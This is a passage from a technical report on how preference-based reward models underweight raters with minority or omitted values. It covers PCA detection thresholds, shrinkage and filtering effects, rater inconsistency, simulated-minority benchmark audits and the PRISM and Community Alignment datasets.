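If brevity and sources vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 between the two responses, Carla's weight of 2 on sources makes s = 2, and her fitted weight on brevity is 0.62 instead of 1. If they instead have the correlation of −0.25 from the earlier example, the correlation lowers her fitted weight to 0.5, and the flattening lowers it further to about a third. *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (2023) gives a formula that covers both effects. For a rater who cares only about sources,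 like the ten in the 100-rater example, the model always predicts 50%, which would also be the correct prediction for someone tossing a coin.

Flattening alone shrinks all of Carla's coefficients by the same factor, so it doesn't change her vote in a jury that uses only rankings. But if a developer averages scores across raters, Carla has less influence than a rater who likes brevity as much as she does and has no other concerns.

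Econometricians who model choices between products or travel routes treat the same effect as a matter of scale. In their standard model, the utility of each option is the sum of a modeled part and a random error, and the difference between two errors has a logistic distribution with variance π²/3. Choices show only which utility is larger, so doubling both parts of every utility changes no choice, and the data determine the coefficients only relative to the size of the error. An omitted quality becomes part of the error and raises that variance to π²/3 + s². Software that assumes a variance of π²/3 therefore reports coefficients that are too small by a factor of √(1 + 3s²/π²). *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) derives this factor by matching variances. For s = 3 it is 1.93, compared with 2.13 from the first formula. Numerical integration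 gives between 2.1 and 2.2 for leads of up to two points, so the first formula is more accurate here.

Some reward models give each rater an explicit scale, often called a rationality parameter. A larger value means the rater's choices follow the reward function more closely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls one number per rater restrictive because the same person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Carla would show this pattern without being unreliable. Her choices would follow the fitted reward closely when the two responses had equally good sources and poorly when they didn't. With a single parameter, the model would assign her a lower rationality value.

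### How many raters must share a value

A single rater who holds a value the model omits looks noisy, but fifty raters who share that value all depart from the model in the same direction, which should make the value detectable. Detection depends on how noisy the estimate for each rater is, and the theory of principal component analysis gives a sharp threshold for it.

Suppose a developer estimates the d reward coefficients of each of N raters separately, with independent errors of variance σ² in every coordinate. A share p of the raters hold an unusual value, which gives their coefficients a component of strength b along some unknown direction. The other raters have no such component. The value adds about p·b² to the variance along that direction, but errors alone also produce high variance along some directions. With 1,000 raters and 4,096 dimensions, the largest sample variance along any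 direction is about nine times σ² even if the raters share no values.

When d and N are both large, the value stands out from the errors only if

p·b²/σ² > √(d/N).

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered this kind of threshold for complex-valued data. Baik and Silverstein (2006), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, extended it to real-valued data and to data that are not normally distributed. For an embedding of size 4,096, b²/σ² must exceed the following values.

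| Raters | Value shared by 1% | By 5% | By 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 202 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 13 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Below the threshold, the largest sample variance is what errors alone would produce and carries no information about the value, as *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) describes. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) explains that the leading component is then essentially uncorrelated with the true direction. The estimate is still poor just above the threshold. A formula in *A Guide for Sparse PCA* implies that at twice the threshold, with 1,000 raters, the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.61 with the true one. This gives a pairwise accuracy of about 71% for a rater who cares only about this value.

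Recruiting more raters helps only if some of them hold the value. When fifty of 1,000 raters hold it, b²/σ² must exceed 40 for the value to be distinguishable from noise. If the developer adds 9,000 raters who are indifferent to the value, that threshold rises to 128.

Choices also limit how large b²/σ² can be. The simplest estimate of a rater's reward direction is the average, over their n comparisons, of the chosen embedding minus the rejected one. If embedding differences have a variance of 1 in every direction, this average has an error variance of about 1/n per coordinate. Its expected length along the rater's value is at most √(2/π), or 0.80, when the value decides every choice. So b²/σ² can't exceed 0.64n, however strongly the rater feels. By this estimate, finding a value shared by 5% of 1,000 raters takes at least 64 comparisons per rater, and finding one shared by 5% of 100,000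 takes about seven. Bose and colleagues' training split of PRISM had fewer than four comparisons per rater.

The successful control experiment by Eldagla and colleagues tested a much easier case than a value held by 5% of raters. The preference they planted in PRISM's embeddings divided all the raters into two opposing groups, so p was 100%. At the strength where accuracy reached about 83%, the planted signal was also half as long as a typical embedding difference, far more than one direction out of 4,096 would usually account for.

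The threshold is only a rough guide to real reward models. It depends on errors being equally large in every direction and for every rater, but real raters supply different numbers of comparisons, and real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 400 dimensions, the threshold for a value within them would be about a third as high. Reward models also fit the basis and the weights jointly, without first estimating each rater separately. Finally, the threshold is specific to principal component analysis. Perry and colleagues find cases with sparse hidden directions where other tests succeed below it, although some of these tests would take far too long to run.

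Uneven errors cause a more basic problem, because a direction in which everyone's estimate is noisy looks like a direction in which raters differ. Duchi, Feldman and colleagues (2022) prove in *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* that, in general, no method can tell these directions apart with one data point per person. Two data points per person are enough because their errors are independent, so the products of the errors average to zero across people, while the products of the true values don't. Even then, the bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the variance along the weakest shared direction. A value held by few raters adds little variance, so it is the hardest to recover.

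### Penalties that pull raters towards the average

When each rater provides little data, most methods keep individual estimates close to the average. Eldagla and colleagues write each rater's weights as w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the rater's deviation from it. When fitting the model, they penalize each deviation in proportion to the squared size of its reward function, Vδ_u.

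Suppose 5% of raters deviate from the average by 2 in some direction, the other 95% don't deviate, and each rater's estimate has an error variance of 1. The developer multiplies every estimate by the factor c that minimizes the average squared error. The variance of the true deviations is about 0.05 × 2² = 0.2, so the best c is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or one-sixth.

| Raters | Squared error without shrinkage | With the best shrinkage |
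|---|---|---|
| 95% with no deviation | 1 | 0.03 |
| 5% with a deviation of 2 | 1 | 2.81 |
| Average | 1 | 0.17 |

Shrinkage cuts the average error by five-sixths but nearly triples the error for the minority, whose fitted deviation is about 0.33 instead of 2. A developer who tunes the penalty to maximize average accuracy will choose this result.

The penalty can also affect raters unevenly, because Eldagla and colleagues average the loss over comparisons but the penalty over raters. A rater with a tenth of the usual number of comparisons therefore faces a penalty ten times as heavy relative to their data. This is sensible if such raters are like everyone else, but harmful if a group with unusual values also tends to answer fewer questions. On the study's real data, however, the penalty did not explain why individual terms added nothing to average accuracy, since the result stayed the same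 when the researchers varied the penalty's strength from 16 down to zero.

### Losses and filters that discount dissent

Other methods assume that some labels are wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists filtering, label smoothing and robust loss functions among the defences developers use on preference data. It also notes that traditional quality checks are hard to apply to this data because, when raters differ in what they like, there is no correct label to check against.

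One standard robust loss assumes that a fixed share of choices, say 10%, are the reverse of what the rater meant. Suppose the model scores the rejected response four points above the chosen one. Under the ordinary logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a size of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Under the robust loss it is only 0.12, because the choice is treated as a probable slip. This protects the model against slips, but the choices that most contradict a fitted model also include those in which an omitted value outweighed everything in the basis, and the model needs those choices to learn that value. Robust versions of principal component analysis have the same weakness if they discount raters who lie far from the fitted subspace, since that distance is the residual.

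Some methods estimate how reliable each rater is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every comparison has one true preference, which nobody observes. Their method alternates between estimating the true preferences from the votes, giving more weight to reliable raters, and re-estimating each rater's reliability from how often they match those estimates. If most raters care about brevity, those who care only about sources would match the majority about half the time. Their estimated reliability would be near 50%, the same as if they had chosen at random.

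Huang and colleagues say that the true preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. Their weighting of comparisons is also fairly mild, since even an evenly split vote keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. More is lost through the labels, because training uses only the estimated true preference and drops the choices of outvoted annotators. The method outperformed standard baselines on alignment benchmarks, as one would expect if most of the disagreement it removed was error.

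In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct evidence on whom such filters remove. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered qualified. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and separate quality checks had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their working lives, and 40 were marked as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with three common measures and removed the lowest-scoring ones step by step. The first, average Cohen's kappa, measures agreement with other annotators beyond chance. The second, CrowdTruth, also relies on agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how often an annotator gives the true answer instead of following a personal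 habit, such as always answering "no".

On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody, which is right for 81% of them. On the safety ratings, kappa and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%. Removing more annotators generally made the remaining opinions less varied, especially with CrowdTruth. When they removed more than about 5% of annotators, all the methods moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine annotators.

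The filters failed because they were designed to catch random answers, while most spammers were indistinguishable from genuine annotators and the rest gave unusually fixed answers. Someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with other people, so a filter based on agreement keeps them and removes a sincere dissenter. The data were ratings and survey answers, not comparisons between responses, and Fleisig and colleagues measured the spread of opinion without testing whether the removed dissenters shared a value. Their results show that such filters remove genuine disagreement, but not how often they remove an entire group.

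### How inconsistent people are

There are good reasons to treat much disagreement as noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If their answers on the two occasions were independent, no model could predict their choices with more than 80% accuracy, however many basis functions it had. Raters are more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, although agreement between annotators was modest.

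People can have stable values and still repeat only 68% of their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Carla would repeat only about 71% of hers, because in many comparisons she likes the two options almost equally.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that many responses don't reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. They examined 44 PRISM cases in which the text was identical and judged that 25 involved no real preference. For raters like these, the correct deviation is zero, and shrinkage improves predictions by removing a spurious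 pattern.

Unlike the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested, this approach compares people with themselves rather than with others, so it poses much less risk to Carla. It still changes whose views count. Removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inconsistency has a systematic direction. Part of this difference could also come from the scale, since a person who rates everything close to 100 can't differ from themselves by much. Someone who gives every prompt the same score is perfectly consistent, even though fixed answers exposed the detectable spammers in the other study. The approach also depends on the paired prompts being similar enough to deserve the same score. The PluriHarms pairs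 were different prompts that an embedding model placed close together, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves thought that one prompt should score as more harmful in four of the seven pairs. A rater who cares about a distinction that the embedding barely reflects could look inconsistent for that reason alone.

### Telling an unusual rater from a random one

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices alone can't show why raters disagree. If a question splits raters evenly, they may all be guessing, they may form two camps that each answer consistently, or they may have no preference and pick something because they have to. All three produce identical data. Allowing raters to answer "no preference" identifies the last case, and asking the same raters again separates the other two. If the two options are scored +1 and −1, the rate at which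 two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals half the variance between raters in their average answers. This difference is 50 percentage points for two consistent camps of equal size and zero for guessers.

This test is weak for small groups. Suppose ten raters in a hundred always choose the better-sourced response and the other ninety choose at random. On average, two different raters disagree 49.5% of the time, and a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer 45% of the time. The developer would need about 500 repeated answers for that 4.5-point gap to be twice its standard error. Repeats are more useful for checking one rater. With 50 repeats, a guesser has about a 3% chance of matching 32 or more earlier answers, while Carla has a nearly 90% chance. The developer should leave enough time for people to forget their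 first answers, and should swap the order of the responses to catch anyone who always clicks on the left.

A developer can also measure split-half agreement, which doesn't require repeated questions. The developer randomly divides a rater's comparisons into two halves, fits an individual deviation to each, and checks whether the deviation from one half predicts the choices in the other better than the shared model does. This is similar to the method Duchi and colleagues use, since the errors in the two halves are independent. But a single rater rarely makes enough comparisons to estimate thousands of coefficients twice.

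The developer can overcome this shortage by pooling the raters whom the model predicts badly and checking whether they agree with each other. To do this, the developer fits a new reward function to some of these raters and tests it on the rest. Fifty raters who share a value could reveal it this way once b²/σ² reached about 5, whereas finding them blindly among 1,000 requires a ratio of 40. If the pool also included fifty people who answered at random, the ratio would need to be about 10. The developer must pick the raters using one set of comparisons and test them on another. Otherwise even guessers will seem to agree, because the developer selected them for choices that happened to go against the shared model.

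| Kind of rater | Repeats, order swapped | Split halves | Agreement with other badly predicted raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | About 50% | None | None |
| Always clicks on the left | 0% | None | None |
| Has a concern that nobody shares | High | Yes | None |
| Has a value that the embedding lacks | High | None | None |
| Shares an omitted value with a group | High | Yes | Yes |

Each entry assumes enough data, and "none" often means only that there was too little. The tests also can't distinguish a value from a stable habit or a different reading of the instructions. To use an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive would both pass every consistency check.

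Repeating questions is the test that doesn't depend on the embedding, but it is also the one that existing data least often allow. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) could not directly measure the consistency of human raters because the preference data had no repeated questions. The simulated raters in their other two datasets were perfectly consistent by construction. One of these simulated raters agreed with the majority vote on just 33% of comparisons, so a filter based on agreement would probably have removed it even though it never contradicted itself.

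## Experiments with simulated minority raters

When a reward model mispredicts a human rater's choice, either the model or the rater may have made a mistake, and nobody knows the rater's true reward function well enough to tell which. With simulated raters, the experimenter writes each rater's reward function in advance, and the rater always picks the response that function scores higher. Every wrong prediction is therefore the model's error, and the experimenter can easily count how many errors involve raters with unusual preferences.

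### Two benchmarks with unequal populations

Zhao and colleagues published the most direct audit of this kind in June 2026, using two existing benchmarks. The first, *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), contains eight responses from leading language models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, and scores for every response from ten publicly available reward models. A simulated rater is a set of ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and the rater's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores, which is the shared formula with K = 10. The ten reward models are therefore a true reward basis, with a residual of zero for every rater, but a model trained on choices has to learn that basis from them.

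The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly a rater spreads the weight. With a large α, all raters have similar mixtures. At α = 0.01, Zollo and colleagues found that raters clustered tightly around the ten reward models. To get a more biased population, Zhao and colleagues used 0.001, at which about 96% of raters put more than 99% of their weight on a single reward model. They drew 100 raters, so the population amounts to ten groups of roughly ten raters each. Every rater supplied 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing, each between the rater's favourite and least favourite of the eight responses.

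Zhao and colleagues computed a rater's support rate by finding, for each of the rater's comparisons, the share of the other 99 raters who would also score the chosen response above the rejected one, and then averaging these shares. The 15 raters with the lowest support rates formed the minority. Since the camps are about equally large, these 15 are unusual mainly because they follow reward models, probably just one or two of the ten, that the others tend to contradict. They get little support from the other camps, whose overlapping preferences raise each other's support rates. This makes the 15 more like off-subspace raters than a numerical minority.

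*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) introduced the second benchmark, DSP (domain-specific preferences), in which ChatGPT answers the same questions in styles suited to academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Zhao and colleagues added the plain answer as a fifth style and simulated 500 raters who each always prefer one style. Of these raters, 60% prefer the academic style, 25% business, and 5% each entertainment, literature and plain answers. The rejected response is a random pick from the other four styles. A rater's support rate on DSP is the share of raters with the same favourite style, so the 75 raters who prefer the three least common styles are a minority in the usual numerical sense.

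### How well earlier methods predicted the minority

The audit compared a single pooled reward model, which ignores who the rater is, with three personalization methods. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses an encoder to compress a rater's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains an additional network to predict a rater's choices from the embeddings of a few earlier ones. P-RLHF, proposed in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), learns a vector for each rater and places it before the text that the language model reads.

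| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |

On PersonalLLM, VPL and GPO predicted the minority's preferences worse than the pooled model did, although, unlike the pooled model, they had information about each rater. On DSP, all three predicted them about equally badly. P-RLHF did far better on both, but its results for the minority were still 19 points below those for the majority on PersonalLLM and 9 points below on DSP.

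Zhao and colleagues also fitted a straight line to raters' accuracy as a function of their support rate, and called its gradient the accuracy–support slope. A slope of 0.74, the value for VPL on PersonalLLM, means a rater with a support rate 10 points higher has an accuracy about 7.4 points higher on average. A slope of zero would mean accuracy doesn't depend on how widely others share a rater's preferences. On PersonalLLM, the slope was 0.77 for the pooled model, 0.80 for GPO and 0.52 for P-RLHF. On DSP, it was between 0.64 and 0.68 for all methods except P-RLHF, where it was 0.24.

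These methods feed information about the rater into a neural network instead of using an explicit linear basis, so there is no K to vary and no reward subspace from which to measure a residual. The audit shows that a shared model can neglect raters with little support even when its form allows it to make different predictions for each rater. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which sums the loss over all comparisons, so widely shared preferences have more influence and move the model more consistently in one direction. The linear models in this report also sum the loss over all comparisons, but the audit didn't test them.

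### Why accuracy can fall below 50%

A model should be about 50% accurate for a rater whose main value is missing from the basis, as it was for the ten sources raters in the earlier example. Several figures in the table are much lower. GPO's 34% on PersonalLLM comes from 300 test comparisons, 20 for each of the 15 minority raters, and random guessing would score that low less than once in ten million attempts. Models score this far below chance because they have learned the majority's preference and predict it for raters who want the opposite.

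Li and colleagues explain this for pooled models by proving that, when many raters judge the same pair of responses, the model's best-fitting probability for each response is its share of the votes. If 85% of raters choose one response, the model predicts that every rater has an 85% chance of choosing it.

Suppose that, on DSP, a pooled model always ranks the academic answer first, the business answer second, and the other three styles below them in some order. For a minority rater, the rejected response is academic or business half the time, and the model gets all of those comparisons wrong. The other comparisons are between two minority styles, and the model gets half of them right on average, so its expected accuracy is 25%. The pooled model, VPL and GPO scored between 31% and 34% for minority raters, which suggests that VPL and GPO learned almost nothing about individual raters and applied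 roughly the same ranking to everybody.

Reward models can also make these errors with high confidence. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a simulated rater who likes literary answers saw two responses to a question about what people need for a successful job hunt. The rater chose a rhyming poem over a response in the voice of an experienced researcher. P-RLHF scored the poem 3.77 points lower, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a 2% chance that this rater would choose it.

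Accuracy far below 50% is in one respect easier to fix than accuracy of exactly 50%, because reversing every prediction turns 34% into 66%. A single signed weight per rater is enough to reverse the predictions, and 20 comparisons would reveal the correct sign about nine times in ten. On DSP, reversing the pooled model's predictions for the minority would give 68.5% accuracy, close to P-RLHF's 69.67%. Much of P-RLHF's advantage on DSP could therefore come from learning that some raters dislike what most people like, without learning which style they prefer. A linear model with signed weights should be able to learn at least this reversal.

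### Does the choice of minority create the gap?

A pooled model's accuracy for a rater is almost bound to rise with that rater's support rate, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction has to do poorly on raters who disagree with most others. If a model predicted each choice by copying a randomly selected other rater, its accuracy for every rater would equal their support rate, and the slope would be exactly 1. The pooled model's slope of 0.77 is therefore unsurprising. A personalized model could in principle predict all raters equally well, so P-RLHF's slope of 0.52 is informative about the method.

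Selecting the 15 raters with the lowest support could still exaggerate the gap. Every population has a bottom 15%, even if its members barely differ. If the support rates and accuracies come from the same comparisons, some raters will be in the bottom group partly by chance, because most others happened to disagree with them on their few test comparisons. A shared model would probably get those comparisons wrong too. This selection effect can't explain the gap on DSP, where Zhao and colleagues assigned the styles before collecting any comparisons.

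Most of the original accuracy gap between majority and minority raters must come from training on everyone together, not from the minority's preferences being harder to learn. They could have been harder, since a reward model with erratic scores would disagree with the other nine and also be difficult to predict from 20 comparisons. But when Zhao and colleagues trained P-RLHF further on the minority's comparisons alone, its accuracy for the minority rose to 86.67% on PersonalLLM, less than three points below its original accuracy for the majority, and to 82.73% on DSP. The network could therefore represent the minority's preferences well, and 20 comparisons from each minority rater were enough to learn them.

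### One dissenter among eight

In their evaluation of eight methods, Dong and colleagues used a stricter definition of a minority, counting a rater as one only if they agreed with the majority vote on less than half of the comparisons. Under this definition, a population may have no minority. Their version of PersonalLLM had eight raters, each of whom followed one reward model. Agreement with the majority ranged from 33% to 93%, and the eighth rater, at 33%, was the minority.

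The results below are for six of the methods, with the accuracies of the other seven raters averaged.

| Method | Minority rater | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 35% | 77% |
| Rater's ID added to the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| P-RLHF, as a reward model | 57% | 88% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |
| A separate model for each rater | 71% | 82% |

VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight raters. Unless someone copied the row by mistake, VPL's encoder had no effect on its predictions. This fits the audit, where VPL was never more accurate than the pooled model for either group.

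P-RLHF was the most accurate method on average, but it helped the minority rater less than its average suggests. Reversing the pooled model's predictions would have given this rater an accuracy of 65%, eight points more than P-RLHF achieved. By the angle formula given earlier, this rater's 33% agreement with the majority corresponds to a cosine of about −0.51, so reversing the majority's reward function can capture only about 26% of the squared length of this rater's reward function, and the remaining 74% requires other basis functions.

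The minority rater was 42 points behind the others with the pooled model but 11 points behind with a separate model for each rater. This suggests that about a quarter of the gap remains without sharing, presumably because this rater's reward model is harder to learn. That is a larger share than the audit's check suggested, though it comes from a single rater. Two of the other raters did worse with separate models than with the pooled model, by two and five points. Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy on a standard safety test fell from 92% to 88% after they fitted the reward model to individual PersonalLLM raters.

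GPO's results contradict the audit, where it was the worst method for the minority, at 34%. In this experiment it was the best, at 81%, though it fell below 50% for two raters in the majority, and the pooled model predicted both of them better. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the number of raters and the amount of data. Dong and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 comparisons. In another of their tests, GPO adapted quickly to a new rater, reaching 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons, close to the 85% of a separate model trained on the full data. GPO's treatment of minorities probably depends heavily on the setup, and one simulation is not enough to rank these methods by fairness.

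Dong and colleagues also tested six simulated raters from the P-SOUPS dataset, in three pairs with opposite preferences, such as for concise or detailed answers. Each rater agreed with the majority vote on between 51% and 59% of comparisons, so there was no minority, and the pooled model was no better than chance on average. Even without a minority, sharing through P-RLHF gave lower accuracy than separate models with 1,000 comparisons (55% against 74%) but higher accuracy with 50,000 (86% against 80%).

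### Two camps and a small number of shared vectors

An experiment by Li and colleagues bears more directly on rank. They took ten people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their judgements with a rule, under which seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. In one version of P-RLHF, each rater's vector is a weighted mixture of K shared vectors. This is the same idea as a reward basis, except that the mixture goes into the language model's input and affects the scores nonlinearly. Li and colleagues trained the language model directly on the choices and measured accuracy using the rewards implied by its probabilities.

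| Model | Three raters who prefer short | Seven raters who prefer long |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the rater | 25% | 75% |
| Two shared vectors | 51% | 82% |
| Five shared vectors | 95% | 89% |
| A free vector for each rater | 94% | 89% |

The first row adds up to 100% because the two camps always disagree, so a correct prediction for one would be wrong for the other. Five shared vectors predicted both camps' preferences as accurately as ten free ones did. With two shared vectors, average accuracy for the minority was no better than chance. The standard error was nine points across three raters, which suggests that the model learned some of their preferences much better than others.

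Two vectors should be enough here, one for each camp. In a linear model with signed weights, a single function that measures length would be enough. The model with two vectors therefore failed because training didn't find a solution that existed, and the failure mostly affected the minority. It also learned more slowly than the versions with more vectors. A rank that is just large enough in theory may therefore be too small in practice. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 raters, of whom 14 preferred short summaries, five vectors still gave the minority an accuracy of 94%, so the number of raters was not the obstacle.

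### Learned reward features

Barreto and colleagues tested an explicitly linear model whose true rank they knew. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, the share of its words that are adverbs, and the share that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated rater likes or dislikes every feature, with a weight of +1 or −1. The model was not given these features and had to learn its own from choices on about 61,000 pairs of responses, made by 60 raters by default. Barreto and colleagues then froze the learned features, fitted weights for 500 new raters, and measured accuracy on unseen pairs.

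With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from each new rater, the model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly, compared with 62.6% for a pooled model. Accuracy rose to 76.6% with 30 comparisons and 79.0% with 90, but it was below 60% with five or fewer, worse than the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the pooled model's features, which were learned from data that didn't identify the raters. This raised the pooled model's accuracy to only 62.9%. They conclude that such features don't capture how raters differ. That is plausible, although ten comparisons are also very few for fitting 1,024 weights.

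The population mix depends on p, the chance that a rater likes any given feature. Raters disagree most at p = 0.5 and become alike as p approaches 1. The pooled model's accuracy fell sharply as p approached 0.5. The personalized model's accuracy fell much less, and hardly at all when the model had at least 32 features.

The sum-of-squares argument helps explain why the number of features matters more in a mixed population. Suppose the 13 features vary independently and by equal amounts across responses. At p = 0.5, every direction has the same tally, and the best single function captures 8% of the total squared length. It captures 22% at p = 0.7, the default, and 78% at p = 0.94. The rest is spread evenly over the other twelve directions, so a basis with fewer than 13 functions leaves out some directions that matter as much as others it keeps. This argument doesn't explain why the model benefited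 from having more than 13 functions. As with the two camps, extra functions may give training more chances to find useful ones.

These results are encouraging for raters who combine common tastes in rare ways. At p = 0.7, a rater typically dislikes about four of the 13 features, and only about 2% of raters dislike eight or more. Even those raters have a residual of zero if the basis contains all 13 features. No rater in the experiment cares about a fourteenth feature, so none is off-subspace like Carla. Barreto and colleagues also report only averages over the 500 new raters, which could hide poor accuracy for the most unusual raters.

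One experiment drew the training raters from a different population than the new raters. It fixed p at 0.65 for the new raters and varied it for the training raters. The mismatch lowered the accuracy of both models, but the pooled model lost much more. However, both populations cared about the same 13 features. Even if 94% of the 60 training raters had liked a given feature, about four would still have disliked it.

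The closest thing to an off-subspace rater in these experiments is a reward model left out of training. Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as raters on one dataset and the ten from PersonalLLM on another. In each round, they trained on all but one and then fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 comparisons. A combination of the learned features might not be able to reproduce its scores. With only seven or nine training raters, their choices could shape at most that many independent reward functions, however many features the network had.

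The personalized model matched or significantly beat both the pooled model and the version with personal weights on pooled features "in most cases". Learning features from distinct raters therefore brought no gain for some held-out reward models, and in the remaining cases it did worse than at least one of the simpler methods. Barreto and colleagues kept only comparisons where at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, which should have favoured personalization. They suggest that the gains would be larger with real people, because each reward model already averages over the many people in its training data. That may be right for people whose tastes combine shared features in different ways, but the averaging is irrelevant to someone with a concern that none of the training raters has. The mixed results on held-out reward models are a better guide to how the method would work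 for that person.

### How common and how consistent real minorities are

Simulations can't show how many people are in the position of these minority raters. Zhao and colleagues chose the 15% cut-off on PersonalLLM and the 5% shares on DSP, and Barreto and colleagues chose p. With different choices, the same methods could have looked much fairer or much less fair.

The simulated raters' preferences may not resemble those of any real person. Two reward models can disagree because their developers used different data or different language models, so the most isolated of the ten in PersonalLLM may not correspond to any group of people. Zollo and colleagues say that they don't claim to depict human behaviour with high fidelity, and they offer their raters as a challenging test for new methods.

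Another way to simulate raters is to give a language model a description of a person and have it choose on their behalf. In *PRISM-X* (2026), the description covers the person's demographic background and preferences about AI assistants, and the language model ranks four assistants. Raters simulated this way may understate how much people disagree. When Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 500 such descriptions, a majority of the simulated people picked the same response out of eight for close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half for their own raters. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether current methods can simulate people faithfully, and that benchmarks built on these methods may overestimate what personalization achieves.

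The other large difference is that these simulated raters never contradict themselves. In the PersonalLLM audit, they also faced unusually easy choices, between their favourite and least favourite of eight responses. If real raters had the same preferences but made the opposite choice 20% of the time at random, they would repeat 68% of their choices, as the people in the three-day test did. P-RLHF's accuracy on PersonalLLM would then fall from 89% to 74% for the majority and from 70% to 62% for the minority, even if training had gone just as well. The measured gap would shrink from 19 points to 11, although the model would be no better at predicting what the minority actually prefers. Noisy choices would also make training harder, probably most of all for preferences that few other raters share, which would widen the gap again. Which effect is larger depends on how noisy real raters are and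 how many of them share each value.

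## What the judgements of real raters show

Researchers can measure how noisy real raters are, and how many of them share each value, only if the data link each choice to the rater who made it. PRISM and Community Alignment are two large public datasets that do this. Both also record facts about the raters, so anyone can in principle check whether a shared model fits some groups worse than others.

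### Who the raters were

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited the raters for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, in late 2023. About 300 came from the United Kingdom and 300 from the United States, with each sample roughly matched to the country's census. The rest came from 33 other country-specific studies. The researchers asked each rater to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values, and two about a topic that people around them disagree on. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the rater scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to score at each turn. Raters also described their values in their own words. Despite the effort to recruit widely, the raters were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and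 all used English.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a preference dataset with raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each rater picked the best of four responses, both to set prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. These checks used trick questions with only one relevant response and audits of raters' written reasons, so they were less likely to remove sincere dissenters than filters based on agreement with other raters.

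| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Group attributes | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment, marital status, religion | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |

In this table, a comparison is one choice among all the responses on the screen. Choosing one of four responses gives three pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, so a rater can have many more pairs than comparisons.

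### Separating what raters share from what sets them apart

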